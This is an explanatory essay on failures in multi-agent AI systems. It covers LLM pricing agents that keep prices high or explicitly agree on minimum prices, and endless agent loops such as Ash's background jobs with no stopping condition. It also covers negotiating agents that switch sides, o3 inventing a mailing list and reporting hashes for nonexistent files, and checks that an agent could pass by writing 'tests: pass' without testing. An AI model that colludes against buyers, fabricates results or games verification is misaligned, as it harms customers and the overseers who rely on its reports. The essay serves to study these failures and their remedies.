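Suppose two sellers offer the same item, each pays 10 dollars for it, and there are 100 buyers. If both charge 15 dollars, they split the buyers and each make a profit of 250 dollars. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all 100 buyers and makes 499 dollars, so the other seller has a reason to cut further. The cutting stops at about 10 dollars, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. This outcome is the Nash equilibrium, and economists treat its price as the competitive price. If the products differ a little, some buyers stay with the more expensive one, so the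 competitive price is somewhat above cost. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both shops would charge.

Prices can stay high when sellers compete repeatedly. A seller that undercuts a rival's price of 15 dollars earns 499 dollars once, but it would have earned 500 dollars from two rounds at 15 dollars. If it expects the rival to respond by dropping its price to cost, it earns more by keeping its own price at 15 dollars. Repeated-game theory shows that programs could sustain almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels in this way, but it doesn't predict which price particular programs will reach.

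In 2020, Calvano and colleagues studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error how much each action is worth. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by punishing price cuts. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026), this result depended on careful settings for what the programs remembered, how much weight they gave future profits and how often they experimented.

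In a study that first appeared in 2024, Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learners with language models, which need no such training. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes their main experiment, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. The researchers compared two prompts, both with instructions to pursue long-run profit and no mention of cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but much further with the prompt that included a warning against undermining profitability than with the one that included a statement that a lower price sells more.

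Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes to itself with text that expressed worry about a price war, and let the runs continue. The agents then charged significantly more, which is good evidence that such notes help keep prices high.

### Sellers that ignore each other

Baek and colleagues show that prices can rise without any threats, even if no program looks at a rival's price. Each seller in their model uses a common method called estimate-then-optimize. The seller fits a line to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that would earn the most if the line were right, and repeats the process with the new data. The line is misspecified because it leaves out rivals' prices, which also affect sales.

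A seller that looks only at its own records can calculate that the monopoly price is its best price if its rival's price moves with its own. Suppose two sellers each sell 100 units minus twice their own price plus their rival's price, and the goods cost nothing to supply. The competitive price is then 33.33 dollars and the monopoly price is 50. If one seller raises its price from 30 to 40 while its rival stays at 30, its sales fall from 70 to 50. If both raise their prices from 30 to 40 together, each seller's sales fall only to 60. From its own records, each seller then concludes that a 10-dollar increase reduces its sales by 10, when the reduction would be 20 if it acted alone. A line fitted to those records gives a best price of 50 dollars, the monopoly price.

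This happens only if the sellers' prices move together, which they do without anyone arranging it. In the model, each seller begins by setting random prices independently for a period. If these average 25 dollars for both sellers, each then calculates that it should charge more, so both prices rise at once. The joint rise makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, so both sellers raise their prices again, past 33.33 dollars. Baek and colleagues prove that this joint movement persists.

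If all the sellers start from the same average price, their initial experiments are small, and the process runs for long enough, prices that start below the competitive level rise to the monopoly level, while prices that start between those two levels stay where they began. Prices can also end above the competitive level when sellers start from different average prices. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all pairs of average starting prices lead to this result.

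Each seller's method is reasonable on its own, because sellers often can't see their rivals' current prices and the same method works well for a monopolist. The error is treating rivals' behaviour as random noise when the rivals are reacting to the same kind of data. Studies that Baek and colleagues cite found that prices return to the competitive level if each seller keeps making small, independent random changes. A seller that experiments only at the beginning stops producing the data that would correct its estimate.

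### Language models as sellers

Later work on language-model sellers has found that how a company connects the model to its market can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used the version of Bertrand competition in which the cheapest seller gets every buyer. They first ran seven ordinary learning programs against one another and against copies of themselves for ten million rounds. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended in the competitive region. The clearest exception was UCB, which stayed near the maximum price against a copy of itself.

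Language models then replaced the learning programs. In one arrangement, the model received the full recent price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Two such sellers kept prices high even in this harsh market. In another arrangement, which saves money on model calls, the model received only a summary and chose a mixture of prices for the next 25 rounds. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. The full history made it easy for a pair to recognise and keep a high price, whereas the summary mainly showed that high prices had failed to earn money.

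When Bichler and colleagues paired agents that were set up differently, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to price just below it. Both could then keep their prices above cost, though the prices kept changing. An inspector who read only the prompts and tested only the model would miss much of what determines the price.

Anthropic's post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand price-competition game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private message channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of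 listings.

The case for blaming the agents is stronger in the version with a private channel. Managers who agreed on minimum prices would break competition law in most countries, so an agent that does so arguably breaks an implied part of its specification. An agent that matches a public price does only what a corner shop might do. Removing the private channel therefore removed the clearest evidence of misconduct but did not restore competition. Anthropic links the result to the similarity of agents that run on the same model. Its post doesn't report price levels or the number of runs for this game, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often or how much buyers would lose.

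### Rules that sellers choose from a menu

Most online shops that automate their prices use a simpler tool than these, called a repricer. It follows rules the shop owner sets, such as "if a rival is cheaper, go one cent below". In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked people to build such rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Two sellers' rules then competed for 50 rounds, and the cheaper seller won each sale. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, and the goods cost the sellers nothing.

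Loop gain explains much of what can happen in this game. Two rules that match the rival's price have a gain of exactly 1, so if both sellers start at 10, they stay at 10. If both rules undercut the rival by 1, the price drops to 2 within a few rounds. If a seller instead returns to the maximum whenever its rule would set a price below 2, the price falls in steps and then jumps back up.

Hillenbrand and colleagues varied the help the dashboard gave. Some participants saw a warning about price wars, some could choose from ready-made strategies, and some could ask a chatbot for advice. Most of these changes raised prices. The average price was highest when the dashboard offered a "tit-for-tat" strategy, which copies the rival. The chatbot's advice did not raise prices further. The increase came mainly from higher starting prices and more lenient rules, while the average price hardly changed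 during a game. Matching rules would produce that pattern, since they preserve the sellers' starting prices.

The companies that write these menus may prefer high prices. A marketplace that takes a commission on each sale earns more when prices are higher, and a company that sells repricers keeps its customers if they avoid price wars. Such a menu can produce coordination even if no seller intends it. In another simulation, reasoning language models built the rules themselves, and prices were higher than among people. These models often chose tit-for-tat, while models without reasoning more often undercut their rivals and ended with low prices.

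### What brings prices down

Garra repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and then tested three remedies on it. Without any remedy, the prompt that warned against undermining profitability led to above-competitive prices in 16 of 21 runs, while the prompt that mentioned undercutting did so in only 6.

Warning the agents against such pricing in the prompt reduced the excess but did not remove it. Making them pay expected damages worked better and brought prices close to the competitive level. This method copies a legal penalty by deducting an amount based on the harm from the overcharge and the chance of detection. The idea comes from an economic model by Harrington, in which a fixed fine leaves the long-run price unchanged because the fine is no larger for a high price than for a slightly raised one. The strongest remedy added an active extra seller, which Garra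 calls a random entrant, and pushed prices below the level that competition with such an entrant should produce.

These results favour changing the market over instructing the agents, just as the dining philosophers problem favours changing the protocol. But they come from one model whose prices were much lower than GPT-4's even before the remedies were applied, so the remedies were tested on a weaker form of the problem. A regulator would also find it much harder to calculate expected damages in a real market, where nobody knows the competitive price exactly.

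### Is a high price a failure?

The sellers may well regard high prices as a success, as a company that owned both shops would. In the example with round numbers, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises each seller's income from 2,222 to 2,500 dollars, or 12.5%. Buyers pay 50% more per item and get 25% fewer goods.

Some high prices are failures for sellers as well as buyers. A textbook priced at 23 million dollars does not sell, and the GPT-4 agents in the study by Fish and colleagues sometimes charged more than the monopoly price, which lowers the sellers' joint profit. Prices between the competitive and the monopoly level are a failure only if the specification of the whole system includes the buyers' interests. Including them is reasonable for a public market, and competition law exists largely to protect them. But whether these prices are a failure depends on who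 is entitled to decide what the market is for. The supplier's deadlock raised no such question, because both the supplier and the customer wanted the documents to arrive.

Bichler and colleagues avoid calling such prices "collusion" because the word has a particular meaning in law. Their caution is sensible, since in the model by Baek and colleagues no seller agrees to anything or even knows that its rivals' prices matter. A legal test that requires an agreement would not be met, although the buyers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

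### From the laboratory to real markets

The couplings in these experiments also exist outside the laboratory. Hillenbrand and colleagues cite a 2017 European Commission report, which found that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used software to do so. Baek and colleagues cite a growing number of field studies that link pricing programs to higher prices.

The size of the effect in practice is much less certain. Baek and colleagues simulated sellers using data on apartment rents in Greater Boston and again found prices above the competitive level. But they adjusted the costs in the simulation so that the observed rents counted as competitive. The simulation can therefore show what this pricing method might do in a similar market, but not whether Boston's landlords already charge too much.

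Experiments also leave out much of what limits prices in real markets. Most have two sellers and no newcomers, and Garra's extra seller had the strongest effect of any remedy. Participants in the repricer experiment could not change their rules during a game, whereas a real shop that loses sales can. In many experiments the sellers use the same method, but a real market is likely to mix fixed prices, simple repricers and several kinds of learning program. Price levels from matched pairs are therefore a poor guide to any actual market, although mixing doesn't guarantee competition, as the high-price pairings of unlike agents showed.

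The mechanisms seen in experiments should carry over to real markets better than the price levels. Two programs that match each other's prices will keep a price high in a real shop, as they do in an experiment, provided no third seller undercuts them. A regulator could look for such pairs by recording how each program's price changes when a rival's does, as Eisen did by reloading a web page.

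## Why do agents talking to each other loop, echo and settle on false beliefs?

Two chat agents form a feedback loop when each one's message is the other's next input, just as two pricing programs do when each reads the other's price. Developers train the agents' language models mainly for conversations with people, where the person usually decides when to stop. When a second agent takes the person's place, each agent keeps answering the other. Unless the protocol specifies which agent stops, the exchange continues until one happens not to reply.

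### How long an exchange lasts

Suppose every message draws a reply with probability *q*. The first message is certain, the second has probability *q*, the third *q*², and so on, so the expected number of messages is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). This is 10 if *q* is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If *q* is 1, the exchange never ends. Some exchanges run much longer than the average. When *q* is 0.99, about one in a hundred lasts for more than 458 messages. At that probability, a tester who reads only the first twenty messages would see nothing unusual, although 82% of the exchanges would still be going.

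One agent can end an exchange by not replying. If one agent always replies and the other replies half the time, the exchange averages only three or four messages, depending on who writes first.

Group chats are harder to keep short. In a channel with five agents, each message reaches four others. If each of them replies with probability 0.2, a message gets 0.8 replies on average, a number called the channel's loop gain, and a discussion averages five messages. Adding a sixth agent with the same reply probability raises the loop gain to exactly 1, and the expected length becomes infinite. With a seventh, the loop gain is 1.2 and the discussion can grow without limit, although none of the original agents has changed.

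The amount of text the models process grows faster than the length of the conversation, because a model normally rereads the conversation before each reply. If messages are 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the models reread about a million tokens over 100 messages and about 100 million over 1,000, unless the system trims the history.

### The loop between Ash and Flux

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tried to produce an endless exchange between agents. Their agents ran around the clock on separate virtual machines and had long-term memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, used the language model Kimi K2.5.

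The idea came from a false alarm. The agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It then turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers decided to see whether they could create a real loop, and made four attempts:

1. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped.
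2. The researcher asked Ash to record the time of each check in the file that it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash handed the work to two background programs that had no stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete.
3. Ash contacted Flux to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. It worked out the mistake after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
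4. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question.

Ash and Flux started from a question about how agents coordinate, then designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

Shapira and colleagues give two different accounts of how long the exchange lasted. In the version first posted, in February 2026, it went on for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, a slow rate of fewer than 7,000 a day, and ended when the owner intervened. In a later web version, which links to the chat logs, it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents shut down their own relay jobs. The later figure is probably a correction, so the nine days should not count as established.

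Both agents did what the researcher asked, and neither had a reason to stop. Shapira and colleagues classify the loop as an attack because the person who started it did not own the agents and was using the owner's resources. But a well-meaning user who wanted a lively discussion could easily write the same instruction. If the later account is right, the exchange ended only because the agents departed from their instruction, which benefited the owner.

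An agent can also say it is stopping when it has no way to stop. During a dispute with a researcher, the agent Ash declared "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it replied whenever somebody new addressed it. It couldn't mute the channel, and Shapira and colleagues argue that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without that ability. In another case, an agent told to check email and respond when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly. Its owner eventually fixed this by letting it reply only to unread mail.

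### Agents that swap sides

Even in a conversation that ends on time, an agent can drop its assigned role and mirror its partner. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce study, measured how often this happens. In one example, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer began to write like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel's agent accepted it as if nothing had happened.

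The researchers gave a customer agent and a seller agent private goals and tools, and let them negotiate over cars, hotel rooms or supplies. They paired 22 customer configurations with three sellers and recorded more than 2,500 conversations. Each conversation ended with a deal or after about 12 turns. GPT-4o read every conversation that led to a deal and judged whether either agent had changed roles. Human reviewers checked 150 of its verdicts and agreed with 91.1% of them.

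Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations regardless of the goods, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 17% of conversations when buying supplies and 58% when buying a car. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since two small and medium-sized Llama models echoed in only about one conversation in ten. Letting models reason before they replied lowered the average only from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no further difference.

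The switch came late, at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the initial instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. They also found that customer agents echoed more than sellers, possibly because developers mostly train models to speak for a business. Once the customer has written one message in the seller's voice, both agents continue from a history that includes it, which can make further slips more likely.

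Standard measures of success don't detect the problem, because 93% of conversations ended in a deal. A person who sent the agent to get a good price could not tell from the booking that the agent had argued for the hotel.

Echoing does not fit the definition of an interaction failure well, because one agent is at fault. An agent that stops representing its customer has broken its specification, and a better model in its place would often have prevented the failure. But the conversation with another agent brings the fault out, and an inspector who tested the customer agent alone, or with a person who corrected it, might never see it. The seller's agent had no duty to point out the fault and may have gained from it.

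Explicit instructions to represent only the customer reduced echoing somewhat in some models but left Gemini 2.5 Flash at much the same rate. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns made the conversations disorderly. The most effective remedy was a protocol change that required each reply to state the agent's role in one field and its message in another. The system passed on only the message, and echoing fell to about 9%. This test covered GPT and Claude Sonnet models but not Gemini, which had some of the highest rates, so comparing the headline figures of 70% and 9% overstates the improvement.

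### Where long conversations end up

When two copies of the same model talk without a task, their conversations tend to end up in a similar state. Anthropic described this in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its tests of the model. Pairs of copies drifted towards discussing consciousness, gratitude and then spiritual themes, and some conversations ended in emoji or near-silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points, much as some pairs of pricing rules settle at the same price wherever they start.

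Models that had a task sometimes reached the spiritual stage too. According to the passage quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, models given specific roles in automated safety tests reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. When Anthropic let the free-talking pairs end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before reaching that stage.

The end state depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a later set of Anthropic's tests, in which two copies of the same model talked for 30 turns, with 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Opus 4.6 more often discussed whether its own behaviour was a performance (about 46%), and Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself (about 50%). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*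 (2026) extends the finding beyond Claude. It compares where many models' conversations with themselves ended, and finds that each model's endings occupy their own region. Changing the role or random seed moved the endings within that region, but mostly not out of it.

A small tendency is enough to make a conversation between two copies of a model escalate. If a model answers each warm message with a slightly warmer one, a person will usually change the subject or leave, but a copy of the model will reply more warmly still. Each reply would look normal on its own.

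Agents with a job to do can drift in the same way. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. In the second phase, Anthropic put it under an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that the two spent nights discussing "eternal transcendence" and "infinite perfection" instead of sales strategy. The chief executive also approved Claudius's requests for special deals eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts still fell by about 80% in this phase, so the arrangement had some use, but the approvals were a weaker check than their number suggests.

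### Agreement without evidence

Agents that hear one another's answers can agree on a false one even if each reasons well. Suppose nine agents must choose between A and B, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They answer in turn and hear every earlier answer. If the first two choose A and the third agent's evidence favours B, the odds are still 7 to 3 for A, so the third sensibly chooses A as well. Because it would choose A whatever its evidence, the fourth agent learns nothing from its answer and is in the same position, as is every agent after that, so they all choose A. The majority is wrong about 16% of the time.

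If the nine agents answer before hearing one another, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. The gap widens with more agents. With 25 agents, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time if they answer independently, but still more than 15% of the time if they answer in turn, because the first few answers determine the outcome.

The calculation assumes independent evidence, which copies of one model rarely have. In Anthropic's experiments, agents running on the same model with no guidance on subject matter repeatedly gave their first short story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If nine agents would all make the same mistake, their nine votes provide about as much evidence as one.

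Anthropic tested a harder case, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents must hire one of two candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four strengths, but each agent knows a different one. All four therefore prefer A, although B would win by four to three if they pooled their facts. When they start to talk, each finds that the others agree, but they all prefer A because of the same three facts.

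In Anthropic's version, groups of four copies discussed a choice between two options, such as an investment or a property, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, chose the better option about 85% of the time, while the other models managed 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the discussion was the difficult part. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes in 31% of episodes, so most of these groups gained little or nothing from talking.

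Anthropic compares the result with research on people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows and either keep quiet about the rest or drop it once a consensus forms. An agent that does this is at fault only if its specification requires it to share what only it knows. Mythos 5's score shows that a better model can solve much of the problem, though Anthropic changed all four group members at once.

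Telling agents to trust one another more would create a different problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes and made similar decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A more trusting agent would do better with the candidates and worse with the scouts. In both cases, it helps to check a claim against the evidence for it instead of counting how many agents repeat it.

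### The list of 93 people

False agreement can also last for days in a system with long-term memory. In 2025 AI Digest ran the AI Village, in which four agents worked for two hours a day and shared a group chat. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3, an OpenAI model, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

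All four agents then searched for the list for four days, though people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the four agents and the help desk. According to AI Digest's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that were not there. The timeline's narrative is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, but it quotes the staff directly. One staff member told the agents they were wrong to believe that sign-ups had been lost, and that he thought one of them had hallucinated it and "then you all recorded it to your memory".

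This case began as error propagation. Nobody would have looked for the list if o3 had not made it up. Sonnet may have added a mistake by creating a file when o3 had asked it to find one. AI Digest also notes that the other agents tended to take things at face value and to write o3's "facts" into their memories.

The belief lasted because the agents interacted. Each agent found the list in its own notes, in its colleagues' messages and in the name of a file. These looked like separate confirmations, but they all went back to o3. Correcting one agent was not enough, because the others could tell it about the list again. Suppose a correction convinces each agent independently with probability 0.5 each day, and any agent that still believes in the list persuades the rest by the next day. The belief then ends only when all four agents accept the correction on the same day, which has a one in sixteen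 chance of happening each day.

Still, the four days were not purely an interaction failure. It was reasonable to believe a colleague once, but not to keep searching after several people had explained that the file never existed, whatever the protocol. The coupling between the agents spread one agent's error to all of them, and their poor handling of corrections kept it going.

The same team also lost true information. Gemini 2.5 Pro made better pictures for the story than the ones the team used. It emailed one to the other agents and got no response. AI Digest doesn't know why some information entered the team's memory and some did not. The event still took place, with 23 people in a San Francisco park.

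### Stopping rules and recorded sources

A turn limit is the simplest remedy for endless exchanges, and it is certain to reduce their cost. With *q* at 0.99 and a limit of 20 messages, the average length falls from 100 to about 18. But the limit will cut off some useful discussions, and it must cover everything the agents can start. A limit on chat messages would not have stopped the two background programs that Ash left running. A limit also doesn't prevent a conversation from going wrong before the limit is reached. In the *Echoing* study, most of the role switches happened around turn eight, within the limit of 12 turns.

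Another option is to give one agent the job of ending the conversation, since one agent that stops reliably is enough. Anthropic's test of free-talking pairs gives this some support, because the pairs usually stopped early when they could, though either agent could end the conversation. Naming one agent matters when both tend to be polite or have instructions to let the other finish. That agent also needs a way to stop the conversation, such as a command that closes the channel, because an announcement like Ash's does not end it.

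If each agent gives its first answer before it sees anyone else's, early answers can't decide the later ones. This would not help with a hidden profile, because each agent prefers the wrong option before the discussion starts, and a blind vote for candidate A would be unanimous. There the agents should list the facts they hold before stating a preference. Single agents with all the facts score almost perfectly, which suggests that this would help if the agents list everything. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on common practices, but cautions that its success would depend on the model and the instructions. The AI Village's group chat worked much like such a forum, and the belief in the list spread through it.

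The remedy for that case is to record where shared information comes from. If the shared folder had shown that Sonnet created the file, that it was empty and that its only source was a message from o3, the four agents would have had a single claim to check. The system should write this record itself, because an agent that reports hashes for missing files could just as easily invent a source.

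## What happens when every stage relies on another stage to do the checking?

The agents in the AI Village believed a mailing list existed because each took another's word for it. Agents that work in sequence can rely on one another for checking in the same way. If every stage assumes a required check is another stage's job, no stage performs it, and the system has a verification gap. MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, puts checking failures in their own group. A verification gap is unusual in that group because no agent has to make a false statement or do a check badly, and each stage can report truthfully on the part it did.

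### A release that nobody tested

Suppose an online shop changes its software in four stages. A writer agent changes the code, a reviewer agent reads the change, an approver accepts or rejects it, and a release program installs accepted changes. The shop wants its payment module to work in cents instead of dollars. The order page, a separate module, still sends amounts in dollars.

1. The writer changes the payment module, runs that module's own tests and reports that they pass.
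2. The reviewer reads the changed lines and finds that they do what the writer was asked to do. It runs nothing, because the writer has already reported test results.
3. The approver sees passing tests and a favourable review, and accepts the change.
4. The release program finds the approver's acceptance and installs the change.

A customer who orders a 50-dollar coat now pays 50 cents. One test order through the whole shop would have caught this, and the shop's rules may even require such a test without specifying who runs it. The writer was responsible for one module, the reviewer for the changed lines, and the approver for the two reports. An investigator who asks each stage why it let the change through will be told that it relied on the stage before it.

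*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes such a chain in companies where agents write much of the code. Its case study consists of two short code snippets. The first, from the orchestrator, counts a task as finished if the agent's output includes the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks are open, and the system has at least two confirmations. The second accepts a report if it includes the text "tests: pass". An agent that ran no tests could satisfy both by writing the right words.

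Neither piece of code is defective, since the first only has to keep work moving and the second only checks the form of a report. The problem arises when a later stage treats either result as proof that the software works. After an incident, the human approver cites the automated checks, but those checks rest on the agent's own report, and the orchestrator has confirmed only that the agent finished. Romanchuk and Bondar invented the case as an illustration and took no measurements, so it shows how the chain can form but not how often it does.

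### Approval without understanding

The "responsibility vacuum" in the paper's title is a more specific condition, in which a decision is made but no person or program had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity means enough time, attention and access to the code. Suppose an approver needs 20 minutes to understand a change, which allows 24 changes in an eight-hour day. If agents produce 240 changes a day, the approver has two minutes for each and can sign them all only by looking at the test results instead of the code.

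Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks makes this worse, because each new check gives a hurried approver another quick signal to look at instead of the code. Whether this happens depends on how approvers divide their attention, which the paper doesn't measure. Their argument is also more about who can answer for a decision than about how many defects get through. In the shop, an automated test order would have stopped the release whether or not anyone understood the change.

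A responsibility vacuum and a verification gap can therefore occur separately. An overloaded approver may sign a change that other stages have tested thoroughly, and four stages with plenty of time may all leave out the same test. Extra time helps only in the first case.

It is also debatable whether the overloaded approver is free of fault. Romanchuk and Bondar say that nobody departed from the procedure, which required only a signature. But a signature normally implies that the signer has read the document. If the approver's specification includes a duty to read the changes, signing them unread violates it, even if doing so is reasonable for someone with two minutes.

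### What extra reviewers are worth

A company that finds a verification gap may well add reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 10% of defects, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss a given defect with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the reviewers don't share blind spots and that each works as hard as it would alone.

Shared blind spots account for most of the defects that get past every reviewer. Suppose 5% of defects are invisible to all reviewers, as the shop's defect was to anyone who read only the changed lines. If each reviewer still misses 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining defects. Together the three reviewers miss 5.01% of all defects, about fifty times the 0.1% they would miss if their errors were independent. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would never bring the figure below 5%.

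Language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard's test, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. A system that treats agreement between two models as confirmation will not flag the errors they share.

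The 60% figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so how often the same wrong answer gets through also depends on how often both err. If each errs on 10% of questions and the errors are unrelated, both err on 1% of questions, and the same wrong answer gets through on 0.6%. If the second model errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both err on 5%, and the same wrong answer gets through on 3%.

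Reviewers may also check less because they know that others are checking. Suppose each of the three reviewers skips 40% of its checks at random and does the rest with its usual care. Each then misses 46% of defects, which is the 40% it never checks plus a tenth of the other 60%. All three miss the same defect 9.7% of the time, so together they protect the company about as well as one reviewer that never skips a check.

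### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985) showed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* why reasonable agents might skip a check they all want done. Suppose any of *n* agents can do the check, and one check is enough. An agent that checks loses *c*. If nobody checks, every agent loses *b*, which is larger than *c*. The agents decide without seeing one another's choices.

An agent that checks loses *c* for certain. An agent that doesn't check loses *b* only if the other *n* − 1 agents also fail to check. If each agent fails to check with probability *q*, the expected loss from not checking is *bq*ⁿ⁻¹. When all the agents behave alike, the two expected losses must be equal. If checking led to the smaller loss, everyone would check, and then any one agent could safely stop. If it led to the larger loss, nobody would check, and then any one agent would gain by starting. Setting *c* equal to *bq*ⁿ⁻¹ gives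 *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), so the probability that nobody checks is *q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If a check costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the formulas give these results:

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

A single agent would always check, because the loss would be worse than the effort of checking. Each added agent raises the chance that nobody checks, which approaches 10%, the ratio of *c* to *b*. In the redundancy calculation, by contrast, every extra reviewer helped at least a little. Yet no agent makes a mistake, because each does the best it can given what the others do.

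The same game has a much better solution, in which one agent always checks and the others never do. No agent would gain by changing, the gap never occurs, and the group does only one check. But the agents can't reach this solution unless they know which of them should check.

Pipeline stages also differ from Diekmann's agents in that they act one after another. If the last stage could see that no earlier stage had checked, it would do the check itself, since that is better than taking the loss. The check is therefore missed only when the last stage can't see that the others skipped it. Approval records usually hide this, as Romanchuk and Bondar point out, because the system logs the same approval whether the approver studied the code or glanced at a row of green ticks.

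Language models don't pay for their effort or suffer the loss, so the game does not predict how they will behave. That takes experiments.

### Eight coders and a sepsis classifier

The most detailed experiment compares teams of agents with single agents that run on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked the agents to write a program that reads a hospital patient's record and decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500, and the researchers told the agents that a missed case was fatal.

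The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient. No program could do both, because the test had 28 sepsis cases, so reaching 95% meant catching at least 27. Treating 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of 1,445 dollars per patient. The agents therefore had to compromise, and the share of cases caught served as the safety score.

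In the team version, a manager agent split the program into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The coders couldn't message one another, but they shared a workspace where they could run commands, so any of them could have run the whole program on the patient records. Each arrangement ran about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

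To find out why, the researchers had another language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real records, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points after adjusting for these three behaviours, which statistically accounted for 84% of it. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that this is not a causal estimate, because they did not control which runs included a test.

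Each coder was assigned one module, and may have stopped there because developers train agents to stay within their instructions, not because it expected another agent to do the remaining work. Srinivasan and colleagues call this behaviour sensible in itself, and point out that an agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause harm. On the specification reading, a coder that delivered a correct module was not at fault. The manager is harder to judge, because its job was to divide and coordinate the work, and the prompt may or may not imply that it should test the result.

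Neither adding reviewers nor changing the instructions reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for that safety and should fix any problem it saw in any module.

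Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. Teams with a lead scored 26 points higher than ordinary teams on average, though the lead made no difference with Opus 4.1. When the manager also wrote a document of the safety requirements, the improvement rose to 32 points. Only this combination reliably matched the single agent. The lead helped mostly by getting agents to test and repair the whole program. The document hardly changed how often they did so, but it probably made the coders more cautious inside their own modules.

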